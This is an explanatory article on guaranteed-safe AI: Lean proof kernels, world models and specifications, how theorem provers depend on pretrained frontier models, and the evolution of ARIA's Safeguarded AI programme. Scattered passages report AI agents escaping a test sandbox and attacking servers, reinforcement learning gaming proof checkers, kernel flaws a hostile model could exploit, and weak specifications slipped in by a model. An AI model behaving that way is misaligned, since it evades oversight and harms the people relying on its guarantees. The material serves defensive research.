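# How guaranteed-safe AI projects depend on pretrained frontier language models

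## Guaranteed safe AI, machine-checked proof and pretrained models

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which people accept an AI system, or its output, only when it comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee may be a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family, which includes several earlier proposals. It is a position paper with seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

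The argument for the approach starts from the limits of testing. Before releasing a model, developers mostly rely on evaluations and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Regulators certify aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices more strictly, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI systems of comparable danger, with the burden of proof on the developer.

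Proofs about software are slow and expensive for people to write, so projects in this field, including the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, increasingly use large language models trained on internet text to write them. The method is meant to spare people from having to trust AI systems, but its everyday work now depends on AI systems that nobody fully understands.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

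If an AI system sets the dose for an infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a patient's blood, guaranteeing its safety requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, in this case a set of equations for how quickly the body absorbs and clears the drug. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a certain level. The verifier shows, by a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

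Without a world model, the verifier could check only which outputs the system gives for which inputs, such as the dose it orders for a given reading, and not how that dose affects the patient, which is what matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model that covers every potential future effect relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. It also calls for a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

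A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model behind it, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system keeps to its specification for n steps, then in reality the system will keep to it with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

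The approach in the paper "remains agnostic" about how developers produce and contain the core AI system. If the verifier and the world model together establish that the system or its output satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. The core system can therefore be a language model trained on the web. The paper lists GPT-4 and Claude as candidate systems for one of the applications it sketches, translating programs from C to Rust.

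### Lean and its kernel

AI systems that prove theorems usually use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check them. A single file can contain a piece of software and the proof that it works.

People and AI models usually write Lean proofs as tactics, short commands that each carry out a chunk of reasoning. Lean expands these into a proof term, a formal object that spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. According to Lean's language reference, a bug in a tactic cannot threaten the soundness of the whole, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces. The same applies to mistakes by an AI model. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026)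 says that the kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, and that the AI, the automation and the human guidance all lie outside the trust boundary. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a small trusted checker checks the results of a search that may be untrustworthy.

The division works because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, an older proof system whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of length 40, about a trillion. But guessing a halfway point splits the search into two searches of 2²⁰ strings each, roughly two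 million in all. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at such guesses, since a model can sketch an argument informally, as a mathematician would, and then fill in the formal steps between its main points.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, analyze the general case in which a statistical proposer offers candidates and a deductive verifier accepts or rejects each one. Every check ends within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance, and the verdict doesn't depend on how the proposer found the candidate. They also prove that if no procedure can decide which statements are provable in a theory, a search with a fixed budget will fail to prove infinitely many of the provable ones, however good the proposer is. A system may therefore be safe even when a model fails to prove it safe. The quality of the model affects how many proofs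 a project obtains, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

### A small example

Suppose the makers of the infusion pump want a function that never returns a dose above a set limit. In Lean they could write:

```lean
def cap (limit x : Nat) : Nat :=
  if x ≤ limit then x else limit

theorem cap_le (limit x : Nat) : cap limit x ≤ limit := by
  unfold cap
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl limit
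```

The first two lines define the function, which takes a limit and a requested dose x, both non-negative whole numbers, and returns x if x is within the limit and the limit otherwise. The next line is the specification: for any limit and any x, the result is at most the limit. Everything after the word "by" is the proof. The command "unfold" replaces the function's name with its definition, and "split" divides the problem into two cases. In one case, the function returns x, which is within the limit. In the other, it returns the limit, which is at most equal to itself.

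Lean turns these commands into a proof term. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, as in programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who want to write their own kernels, describes this procedure in detail. If the programmer had written "limit + 1" in the last branch of the function, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel should reject any attempted proof, whether the commands came from a person or an AI model.

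If the proof checker accepts the proof, the inequality holds for every pair of whole numbers. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

A checked proof does not mean that the function is the one the makers wanted. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the same theorem, and the patient would get no drug. To rule that out, someone has to notice the omission and add a theorem that a request within the limit is returned unchanged. The kernel also has no information about whether the limit is a safe dose, whether the number is in milligrams or micrograms, or whether the pump's motor delivers what the software orders, so the world model has to cover these.

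Lean's guide to validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Whether a formal statement means what its author intended is usually called faithfulness. De Moura (2026) said in *Lean*, a lecture at the University of Minnesota, that reading the formal specification and confirming that it is the intended one "remains the human job".

The proof also covers only the function as defined in Lean's logic, not the program that runs on the pump. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that extending the result to the running program requires also trusting Lean's compiler, the further compiler that produces machine code, the operating system and the hardware. A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and it includes Lean's proof-checking kernel. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw that let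 a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

Several precautions reduce this exposure. Programmers have written independent kernels in different languages, and disagreements between them reveal bugs that none would catch alone, according to a June 2026 talk from the Lean project. A tool called comparator checks proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. The kernel then replays the proof, while comparator confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file and not an altered version. Lean's guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, so comparator is the relevant check for a high-stakes proof from a language model. However, it did not protect against the July flaw.

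### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frontier models

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that developers set by training rather than by hand. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, usually from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model with information about whatever people write about, including medicine, politics and computer security as well as algebra.

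Developers then adapt the base model in a stage called post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, such as Lean proofs. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check. A proof kernel is well suited to this because it either accepts or rejects each attempt. In his Minnesota lecture, de Moura relayed a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that reinforcement learning is extremely good at finding any backdoor that gets a proof certified when it isn't real.

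Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a model that its makers present as a specialist theorem prover may be built on a base model trained on the general web. It may also retain much of what the base model learned there.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Familiar examples come from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. California's 2025 law uses a more precise definition. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations on a broad data set and designed for generality of output. Because the definition requires breadth, a model trained only on mathematics would seem to fall outside it, however much computing power was used to train it.

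### Who may write the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a division of labour between humans and AI a year before the definition of guaranteed safe AI appeared. They wanted powerful AI to reach the world only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. It would run on hardware that executes nothing else. Producing such software takes four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans would write the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. AI could do the other three steps, but under the proposal it must not write the proof checker.

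Tegmark and Omohundro reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can validate a safety proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced it. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match what people want from it. They are right about the validity of the proof if the checker is sound, and the flaw of July 2026 shows why the checker's soundness needs attention when the AI that wrote the proof may be hostile. The argument does not extend to the specification. An AI assistant can do harm without any false proof by suggesting a weak specification, like the one that a pump delivering nothing would satisfy. De Moura adds that the checker should not come from the vendor that supplies the AI.

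The argument also doesn't cover what a model does while it searches. Kang and Kim trace two events of 2026 to the same loop of proposal and checking. In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to be solving exercises in an isolated test environment broke out of it and attacked servers at the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts.

A knowledge-restricted prover is a theorem-proving AI that its developers train without general text, so that it has little or no information about people and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in their discussion of the verifier. Developers would train this agent only on mathematics and computer science to limit its potential for seeking power.

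They are therefore agnostic about the core AI system but more specific about the AI that writes the proofs. In practice, developers have instead moved towards provers pretrained on the internet. If projects that rest their safety on proof rely on such models, how does that affect the guarantees they offer, and is there still a place for a prover that knows only mathematics?

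## Ways a project can depend on a pretrained model

The infusion pump project could depend on a language model in several ways. The model might write the proof that no dose exceeds the limit, suggest the limit itself, or translate the textbook exercises on which another company trained the project's prover. A mistake by the model would endanger the patient in only some of these cases.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. This ranges from total dependence, in which any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative. The less A can tolerate B's failures, the greater its trust in B.

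A project depends on a model for capability if it could not do the work without the model. It depends on the model for trust if its guarantee would fail when the model was wrong or hostile. It depends on the model for supply if the work would stop when the provider withdrew the model, changed it or raised its price.

### A test for each kind

The test for capability dependence is how much of the work a team could still finish without the model, with the same staff, deadline, budget and other tools. The deadline and budget matter because people could write many of these proofs by hand given enough years.

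ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, asked for a similar comparison when it offered £18m for specialised machine learning. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools met each technical objective, then forecast their own progress while allowing for general improvements in AI. ARIA soon dropped the award because it forecast that many of the capabilities would arrive "by default", according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The comparison would have measured what a specialised system adds to general models. To find out how far its system depends on general models, a team also has to test the system without them.

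A project doesn't have to trust the model if its guarantee would still hold had an enemy of the project written all of the model's output. This is the case if people have written or checked the theorem and every definition it uses, and the comparator tool then accepts the proof. In its strictest mode, according to Lean's guide to validating proofs, comparator runs several independently written kernels. It also rejects any axiom outside a permitted list. Without this check, an enemy could add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The project still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the isolated environment in which it builds the proof, at least one of the kernels, and whoever checked the theorem and its definitions.

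A project depends on a provider for supply if the team couldn't carry on with another model or its own copy were the provider to switch the model off tomorrow. Substitutes exist for many proof-writing tasks. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a leaderboard for formally verified mathematical proofs, three Claude models scored 100 per cent at the end of October 2026, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 99. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether the models are interchangeable on harder jobs, and a team may have built its tools around one of them. ARIA doesn't tie its cybersecurity teams to a supplier, and its *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* tells them to take whatever AI they can get. A team that follows this advice depends little on any one company, but it still needs at least one to keep selling it a capable model.

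### Degrees of capability dependence

A team depends most heavily on a pretrained model when it calls a hosted frontier model, because every attempt at a proof then runs on the provider's servers. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to check VEIL, a compiler that adds zero-knowledge to certain proof systems, so that a proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer-reviewed, and Claude formalised the main theorems in Lean. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but doesn't consider this a substitute for peer review. That seems right, since Lean can't be used to check whether the assumptions are reasonable.

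Other teams fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Kimina-Prover's developers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). They needed the pretrained model only once and could keep a copy.

A team can also train a small prover on data that a larger model wrote. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter prover that learned from the proof attempts of a 671-billion-parameter version, which was fine-tuned from a general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. What the large model learned reaches the small one only through the text of those attempts, but the small prover also started from a pretrained base of its own. A 7-billion-parameter prover was also used to make training data for the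 large one, by filling gaps in proof outlines that DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

The pretrained model plays a smaller part when it only translates the problems a prover trains on. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a model based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million Lean statements (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked its attempts. Many provers depend on pretrained models in this way to some degree, because several widely used training sets contain machine-translated statements. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives LeanWorkbook as one example.

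The least dependent systems use no general text at any stage. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called Minimo, whose neural network starts with random parameters and receives only the axioms of a small field, such as arithmetic. Minimo invents statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. The untrained network would produce gibberish on its own, so the program lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Most of Minimo's early proof attempts fail, but it often proves something else along the way and trains on that too. The theorems it has proved are elementary.

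### Hard cases

AlphaProof's developers first trained its network to predict about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from code and mathematical writing. Suppose another team skipped this stage and trained a network from random parameters on the 80 million translated statements alone. That prover would still depend on a pretrained model, the translator, for capability, because people have formalised only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist in ordinary language. It would not depend on the translator for trust, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that the network can try to prove or disprove. Hubert and colleagues therefore count it as useful training whether or not it matches the original. The team would not need the translator again once it had the data. If the team wanted a prover that contained no information about the world, it would also have to check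 the translated files for comments and variable names that carry such information.

People would have to trust the translator if it also wrote the statements they wanted proved. When AlphaProof attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts formalised them by hand. All three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof, for instance by asking for every function with some property. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a pretrained model, generated hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, then proved the right ones. The system therefore depended on a general model for capability even during the contest, but nobody had to trust that model's candidates. Someone still had to check that each proved candidate answered the question rather than restating it.

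A project that needed a hosted model to write a proof can still keep the finished proof after the model is retired. If Lean's developers find a flaw in the kernel, anyone can run the stored file through the corrected version. The loss of the model matters when the proof needs repair because the program or Lean has changed. For example, Lean's developers removed an old mechanism for trusting compiled code in version 4.35.0, so a proof that refers to it directly would not compile on later versions. Someone would have to rewrite that part, by hand or with another model.

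A specification that a person wrote and a model reviewed is harder to classify. The person could have managed without the model, so the project hardly depends on it for capability. Whether the project depends on the model for trust depends on how the team uses the review. If the review flags that the pump's specification would permit a dose of zero for a patient who needs the drug, the team can check this, and a false alarm only wastes time. If the review flags no problems, the team has nothing to check, so a hostile model would do the most damage by leaving out a flaw. That omission leaves the team no worse off if it would have approved the specification without the review. But if the team read the specification less carefully because a model would also review it, it has come to trust the model, perhaps in the unthinking way that Avižienis and colleagues describe. An edit that the model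 suggests needs the same scrutiny as a line it wrote from scratch.

### Depending on a model for capability but hardly for trust

Lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, is the clearest example of a project that depends wholly on a model for capability and hardly at all for trust. In his Minnesota lecture, de Moura said that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib from C to Lean, passed the library's test suite and then proved the code correct.

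The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, returns exactly the original. It takes up only a few lines, which de Moura showed in a later lecture. A programmer can read them and decide whether this is the property they want. If it is, and the checker is sound, the Lean functions have that property even if the AI that wrote them was hostile.

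This independence extends only to what the theorem covers. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't establish that the output is any smaller or that other programs can read it. It also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a corrupt file from an attacker. The test suite gives some evidence on these points, but without a further theorem, anyone who relies on lean-zip for them is trusting the tests and the AI that wrote the code. Trust dependence therefore has to be assessed separately for each guarantee.

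A project would again have to trust the model if the model also wrote the theorem and nobody read it closely. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical papers into Lean. A separate judge decides whether each formal theorem is faithful to the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions. If the judge is a language model, the guarantee depends on that model's reading. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof-writing scales up, and wants tools that help people audit them by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

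Careless checking would also bring back the dependence on the model. A Lean proof can include code that runs while Lean builds the file. Lean's guide warns that such code can take over the user's computer, after which no later check can be trusted. The kernel can also have flaws. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw of July 2026, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in an independent kernel, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Earlier that month, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel flaw, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. A hostile model might also be able to find such flaws and exploit them.

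Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone having to trust them blindly. But it lists how much they can help as an open question, because that still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A team that distrusts its models has to isolate them, read every definition and do without their advice on specifications, which takes up time the models were supposed to save.

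## How Safeguarded AI came to rely on frontier models

Safeguarded AI has relied on pretrained frontier models since its founding director, David Dalrymple, set out its first plan in early 2024. Every AI component in that plan began as a frontier model. ARIA then intended to pay one organisation £18m to fine-tune such models for the programme. It cancelled the award in late 2025 because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same capabilities. It now funds teams to use whatever models they can get.

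ARIA divides the programme into technical areas, and their numbering has changed. TA1 has always covered the mathematical tools. Until 2026, TA2 covered machine learning and TA3 covered applications. Since May 2026, TA2 has covered applications, and TA3 no longer exists.

### The 2024 plan

In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024), Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed safety limits. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI controller to balance supply and demand on its grid. Frontier models would help engineers write a world model of the grid and a specification of acceptable risk. Developers would train a neural network as the controller, and another model would search for a proof that the probability of harm stayed below the permitted level. If a formally verified checker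 accepted the proof, the company could deploy the controller.

The models for all of these jobs would build on pretrained frontier models. The machine-learning team would copy one frontier model several times and fine-tune each copy differently. Even the controller would start as a copy, which developers would retrain and probably shrink until a prover could verify it.

Dalrymple suggested several ways to train such a controller. In one, the verifier searches for situations in which the controller breaks the specification, and developers add these to the training data. In another, the controller is left unproved, but before each action the verifier must confirm that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can reach a safe state.

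Dalrymple limited the models that help people write world models and specifications to roughly human level, but allowed strongly superhuman ones elsewhere in the workflow. ARIA made this division more explicit in its April 2025 call for machine-learning proposals. Models at or below human level would assist the experts, while a far more advanced system, too dangerous to deploy directly, would produce controllers and proofs inside a secure enclosure. The division makes sense because people have to judge for themselves whether a world model is right, and a superhuman assistant might mislead them in ways they couldn't detect. The more advanced system can produce the proofs because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how capable the prover is.

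Dalrymple also hoped the plan would lead AI developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that such an agreement could be stable, meaning no developer would gain by breaking it alone. This required the research to take less than about 15 years and the guaranteed systems to deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In a later revision of the thesis, he estimated that the prevailing view was 30 years and 3 per cent.

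The controller had to come from a frontier model because the aim was to show that people could use frontier AI safely. In principle, a prover trained only on mathematics could have verified the same controller. A likely reason for using a frontier model as the prover too is that the programme was designing a new language for world models and proofs, so there would be few existing examples to train on. Dalrymple wanted the proof search to use in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from material in its prompt, which large pretrained models are good at.

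### No plan for a prover without general pretraining

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann says the £18m was "originally earmarked for ML fine-tuning". The earlier documents support this. The 2024 thesis assigns proof search to a team that "shall fine-tune frontier AI systems" for that purpose. A year later, ARIA still expected the workflow to "primarily build on mainstream pre-trained frontier AI". Neither document contains a plan for a prover without general pretraining.

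This is surprising because Dalrymple was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which sketched a knowledge-restricted prover and appeared three months after the first version of the thesis. The two documents don't contradict each other, since the paper surveyed options for a whole field and the thesis had to fit a budget and a deadline. But the programme Dalrymple directed, the leading one in the field, never adopted the precaution of restricting the prover's knowledge.

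An applicant could still have proposed such a prover. ARIA admitted that it didn't know which approaches would work and encouraged applicants to list many. It suggested, among other things, using neural networks to guide algorithms for NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Scheduling a fleet of lorries is a typical example. A network could learn to guess where the solutions lie by training on the problems alone, without any text about the world.

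The revised thesis accepted weaker guarantees, a change that would have affected trust more than capability. Dalrymple had at first wanted sound bounds, meaning proven limits on the probability of harm. He now also accepted estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", meaning that the estimates approach the right answer as computing power grows without limit. He accepted these only if the developers used adversarial training, which deliberately seeks out cases where a system fails.

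In practice, a neural network would learn to estimate how likely a plan was to violate the specification, given the world model. The system would reject any plan whose estimated risk was above a threshold. This is quicker than searching for a proof of each plan, because most of the computation happens during training. However, the estimate can be wrong after any finite amount of computation, and no kernel checks it. If a team had built this part on a fine-tuned frontier model, users' trust in the system, as well as its capability, would have depended on that model.

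### The £18m award

In August 2024, ARIA invited expressions of interest in running the machine-learning area and named Yoshua Bengio as the programme's scientific director (ARIA, 2024). In April 2025 it offered £1m in total to up to five teams. Each would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people and three and a half months to develop a full proposal. ARIA funded "a handful of teams" on these terms, then in June opened the competition for the main award to everyone.

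The winner would have had four technical objectives for 2026 and 2027, and ARIA warned applicants not to tackle them in isolation:

- build world models that people can audit and that represent uncertainty
- reason from those models efficiently without reaching inconsistent conclusions
- verify that an action or plan is safe according to the specification
- train controllers that perform well, with a backup for when verification fails.

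In its June 2025 call, ARIA required the organisation receiving the money to be a UK-based non-profit with "world-class cybersecurity" and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and society at large. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. A leading AI company could take part by setting up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. Applicants also needed conditional commitments of at least £3.6m from other funders. They had up to 10 pages to answer the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation.

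ARIA put so much emphasis on governance because it considered the work dangerous. A method for making AI systems that reliably satisfy any specification would also work for a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted the machine-learning team to prevent leaks of its model weights and even most of its concrete ideas for algorithms. The tools in TA1, by contrast, would be open source.

These precautions mattered most if the organisation's models could do things that ordinary frontier models could not. Despite the size of the award, ARIA was not certain that they could. The forecasts it required from applicants already allowed for general progress in AI, and it warned in April that it might fund nobody.

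### Why ARIA stopped the selection

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. ARIA published Dalrymple's explanation on 28 November.

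Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests, and the trend held over the last four or five models. He now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon "by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than he had assumed when he designed the programme.

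The argument is sound if the forecast is right, because the £18m would have bought only a specialised system's advantage over the general models available by the end of 2027. But the evidence Dalrymple cited was indirect. METR measured how long a software task AI models could complete, and writing software is a different skill from describing a power grid accurately or training a controller that someone can verify. Dalrymple also spoke of many capabilities, not all, and didn't match his forecast to the four objectives.

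The forecast has held up well for proofs, as the near-perfect ProofBench scores of October 2026 show. Those scores can't show whether general models will also produce adequate world models or verifiable controllers by default.

The decision also changed who would control the models. Under the original plan, a frontier developer would probably have supplied the base model, but the fine-tuned copies would have belonged to a non-profit with high security and a duty to the public. ARIA described this as a "secure production facility" in which frontier capabilities would remain contained. When ARIA cancelled the award, it gave up the only institution it had planned for that purpose. The capabilities that arrive by default come in products that AI companies own, and each team has to arrange its own containment.

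ARIA moved the money to TA1 and widened its scope. The tools, originally meant for controllers of physical systems such as power grids, would now also cover software and hardware verification, systems of several AI agents, and more informal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Data from power grids, water systems and air traffic control once travelled through dedicated wires but now goes over the internet, which exposes these systems to attack.

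Dalrymple said he favoured information technology because he expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought, and software projects give results faster than physical ones. He also expected AI agents to carry out longer and more complex research by themselves, and wanted people to have tools for overseeing that research.

### The end of the cyber-physical applications

The applications area changed next. In April 2025, nine research teams were working in it, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA had planned to narrow this work to two to four areas in July 2026 and fund full products or pilot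 deployments in each.

In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the call for that second phase. Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions. On the programme's page, ARIA explains that the applications were supposed to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. In ARIA's view, this falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, that the riskiest dual-use AI (AI that people can use for harm as well as good) "might not be made openly available".

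The wording is odd, since it's hard to falsify a claim that something might not happen. ARIA seems to mean that it had planned for a world in which companies or governments kept the most dangerous models off the open market, and that this had not happened. If it had, a gatekeeper could have been the main way for an electricity company to benefit from advanced AI. If the company can instead buy access to a similar model directly, the gatekeeper has to compete with that model on price and convenience. Attackers can buy the same access, which makes it more urgent to protect the grid's existing software.

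Ammann adds a political reason in the 2026 thesis. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a considerable retreat from the original strategy, which depended on developers agreeing to restrict how they used their strongest systems. The change also weakens the case for tight control over the programme's own models, because the programme's security rules can't keep a capability from attackers who can buy it elsewhere.

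### Tools for fleets of AI agents

By the time the new thesis appeared in May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. She plans open-source tools that let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified software, models and control systems. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a proof checker. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

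In 2024, Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning team to fine-tune models until they were fluent in the programme's new modelling language. Ammann now wants to redesign the tools around agents that already exist instead. She points out that existing proof systems were made for people, who write text files and work on a few problems at a time.

Suppose a hundred agents are trying to prove that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. In the design Ammann outlines, each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database, so none would have to wait for the others. The database would keep a record of failed attempts, and would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, which an agent could search and take apart more easily than text. An agent could require a proof before a result is added, and every theorem in the database would then be true, as long as the checker was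 sound and the axioms were right. The checker might run on the same machines as the language model to speed up each round of guessing and checking.

An ordinary written proof may be too hard to produce for a system this complicated, so the agents would also look for other kinds of certificate. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. Finding such a function by hand is impractical for a neural controller, but developers can train a small neural network to act as one, and checking it is far easier than finding it.

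A network of this kind learns from the equations or behaviour of the system it certifies and needs no internet text. Safeguarded AI therefore still has a narrow use for neural networks with no general knowledge, but the agents that set up the training and decide what to certify would be general models.

Building tools for existing agents leaves the problem that general models can't have learned a language the programme is still designing, though they have seen a lot of Lean and other established languages in training. Fine-tuning was meant to teach them the new language. Without it, the agents have to learn the language from documentation and examples in their prompts, or AI companies have to train their models on it, as Dalrymple hopes they will.

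### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened a £20m call for proposals on 20 May 2026, with cybersecurity as the first test of the new approach. The call is meant to find out whether AI can make formal methods practical for defending important systems on a large scale. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software and hardware.

ARIA had a precedent for this in HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. HACMS built verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break, including software for a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

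Ammann made the case for the call in a letter to British technologists, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She argued that AI models that find software flaws help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install the repairs, often on old systems that are hard to shut down. Each repair fixes only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. General-purpose models had recently become good enough at proofs to make this worth trying on important software.

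The call provides about £2.5m to £3.5m each for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify security-critical software. A single "red team" attacks what they build, and no organisation can take both roles. In each eight-week sprint, the blue teams spend six weeks building and proving, the red team attacks for one week, and the blue teams spend the last week studying its report and choosing a new target with ARIA. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its targets as AI improves.

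ARIA uses a red team even for software that has been proved secure, because the specification may be incomplete, a blue team may have overlooked a method of attack, or an assumption may fail once the software is in use. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it can look for these weaknesses before its attack week begins.

ARIA judges blue-team proposals on six criteria:

- the importance of the target
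- how precisely the team has defined the target, the threat and the remaining assumptions
- whether AI is a "load-bearing part of the workflow"
- how responsibly the team handles risks and presents its claims
- the strength and motivation of the team
- the benefit to the UK.

ARIA's criterion on AI not only permits teams to use it but favours those whose work depends on its capabilities. A strong proposal uses AI "in ways that would not be tractable through human effort alone", and ARIA warns that proposals without AI at their centre are unlikely to succeed.

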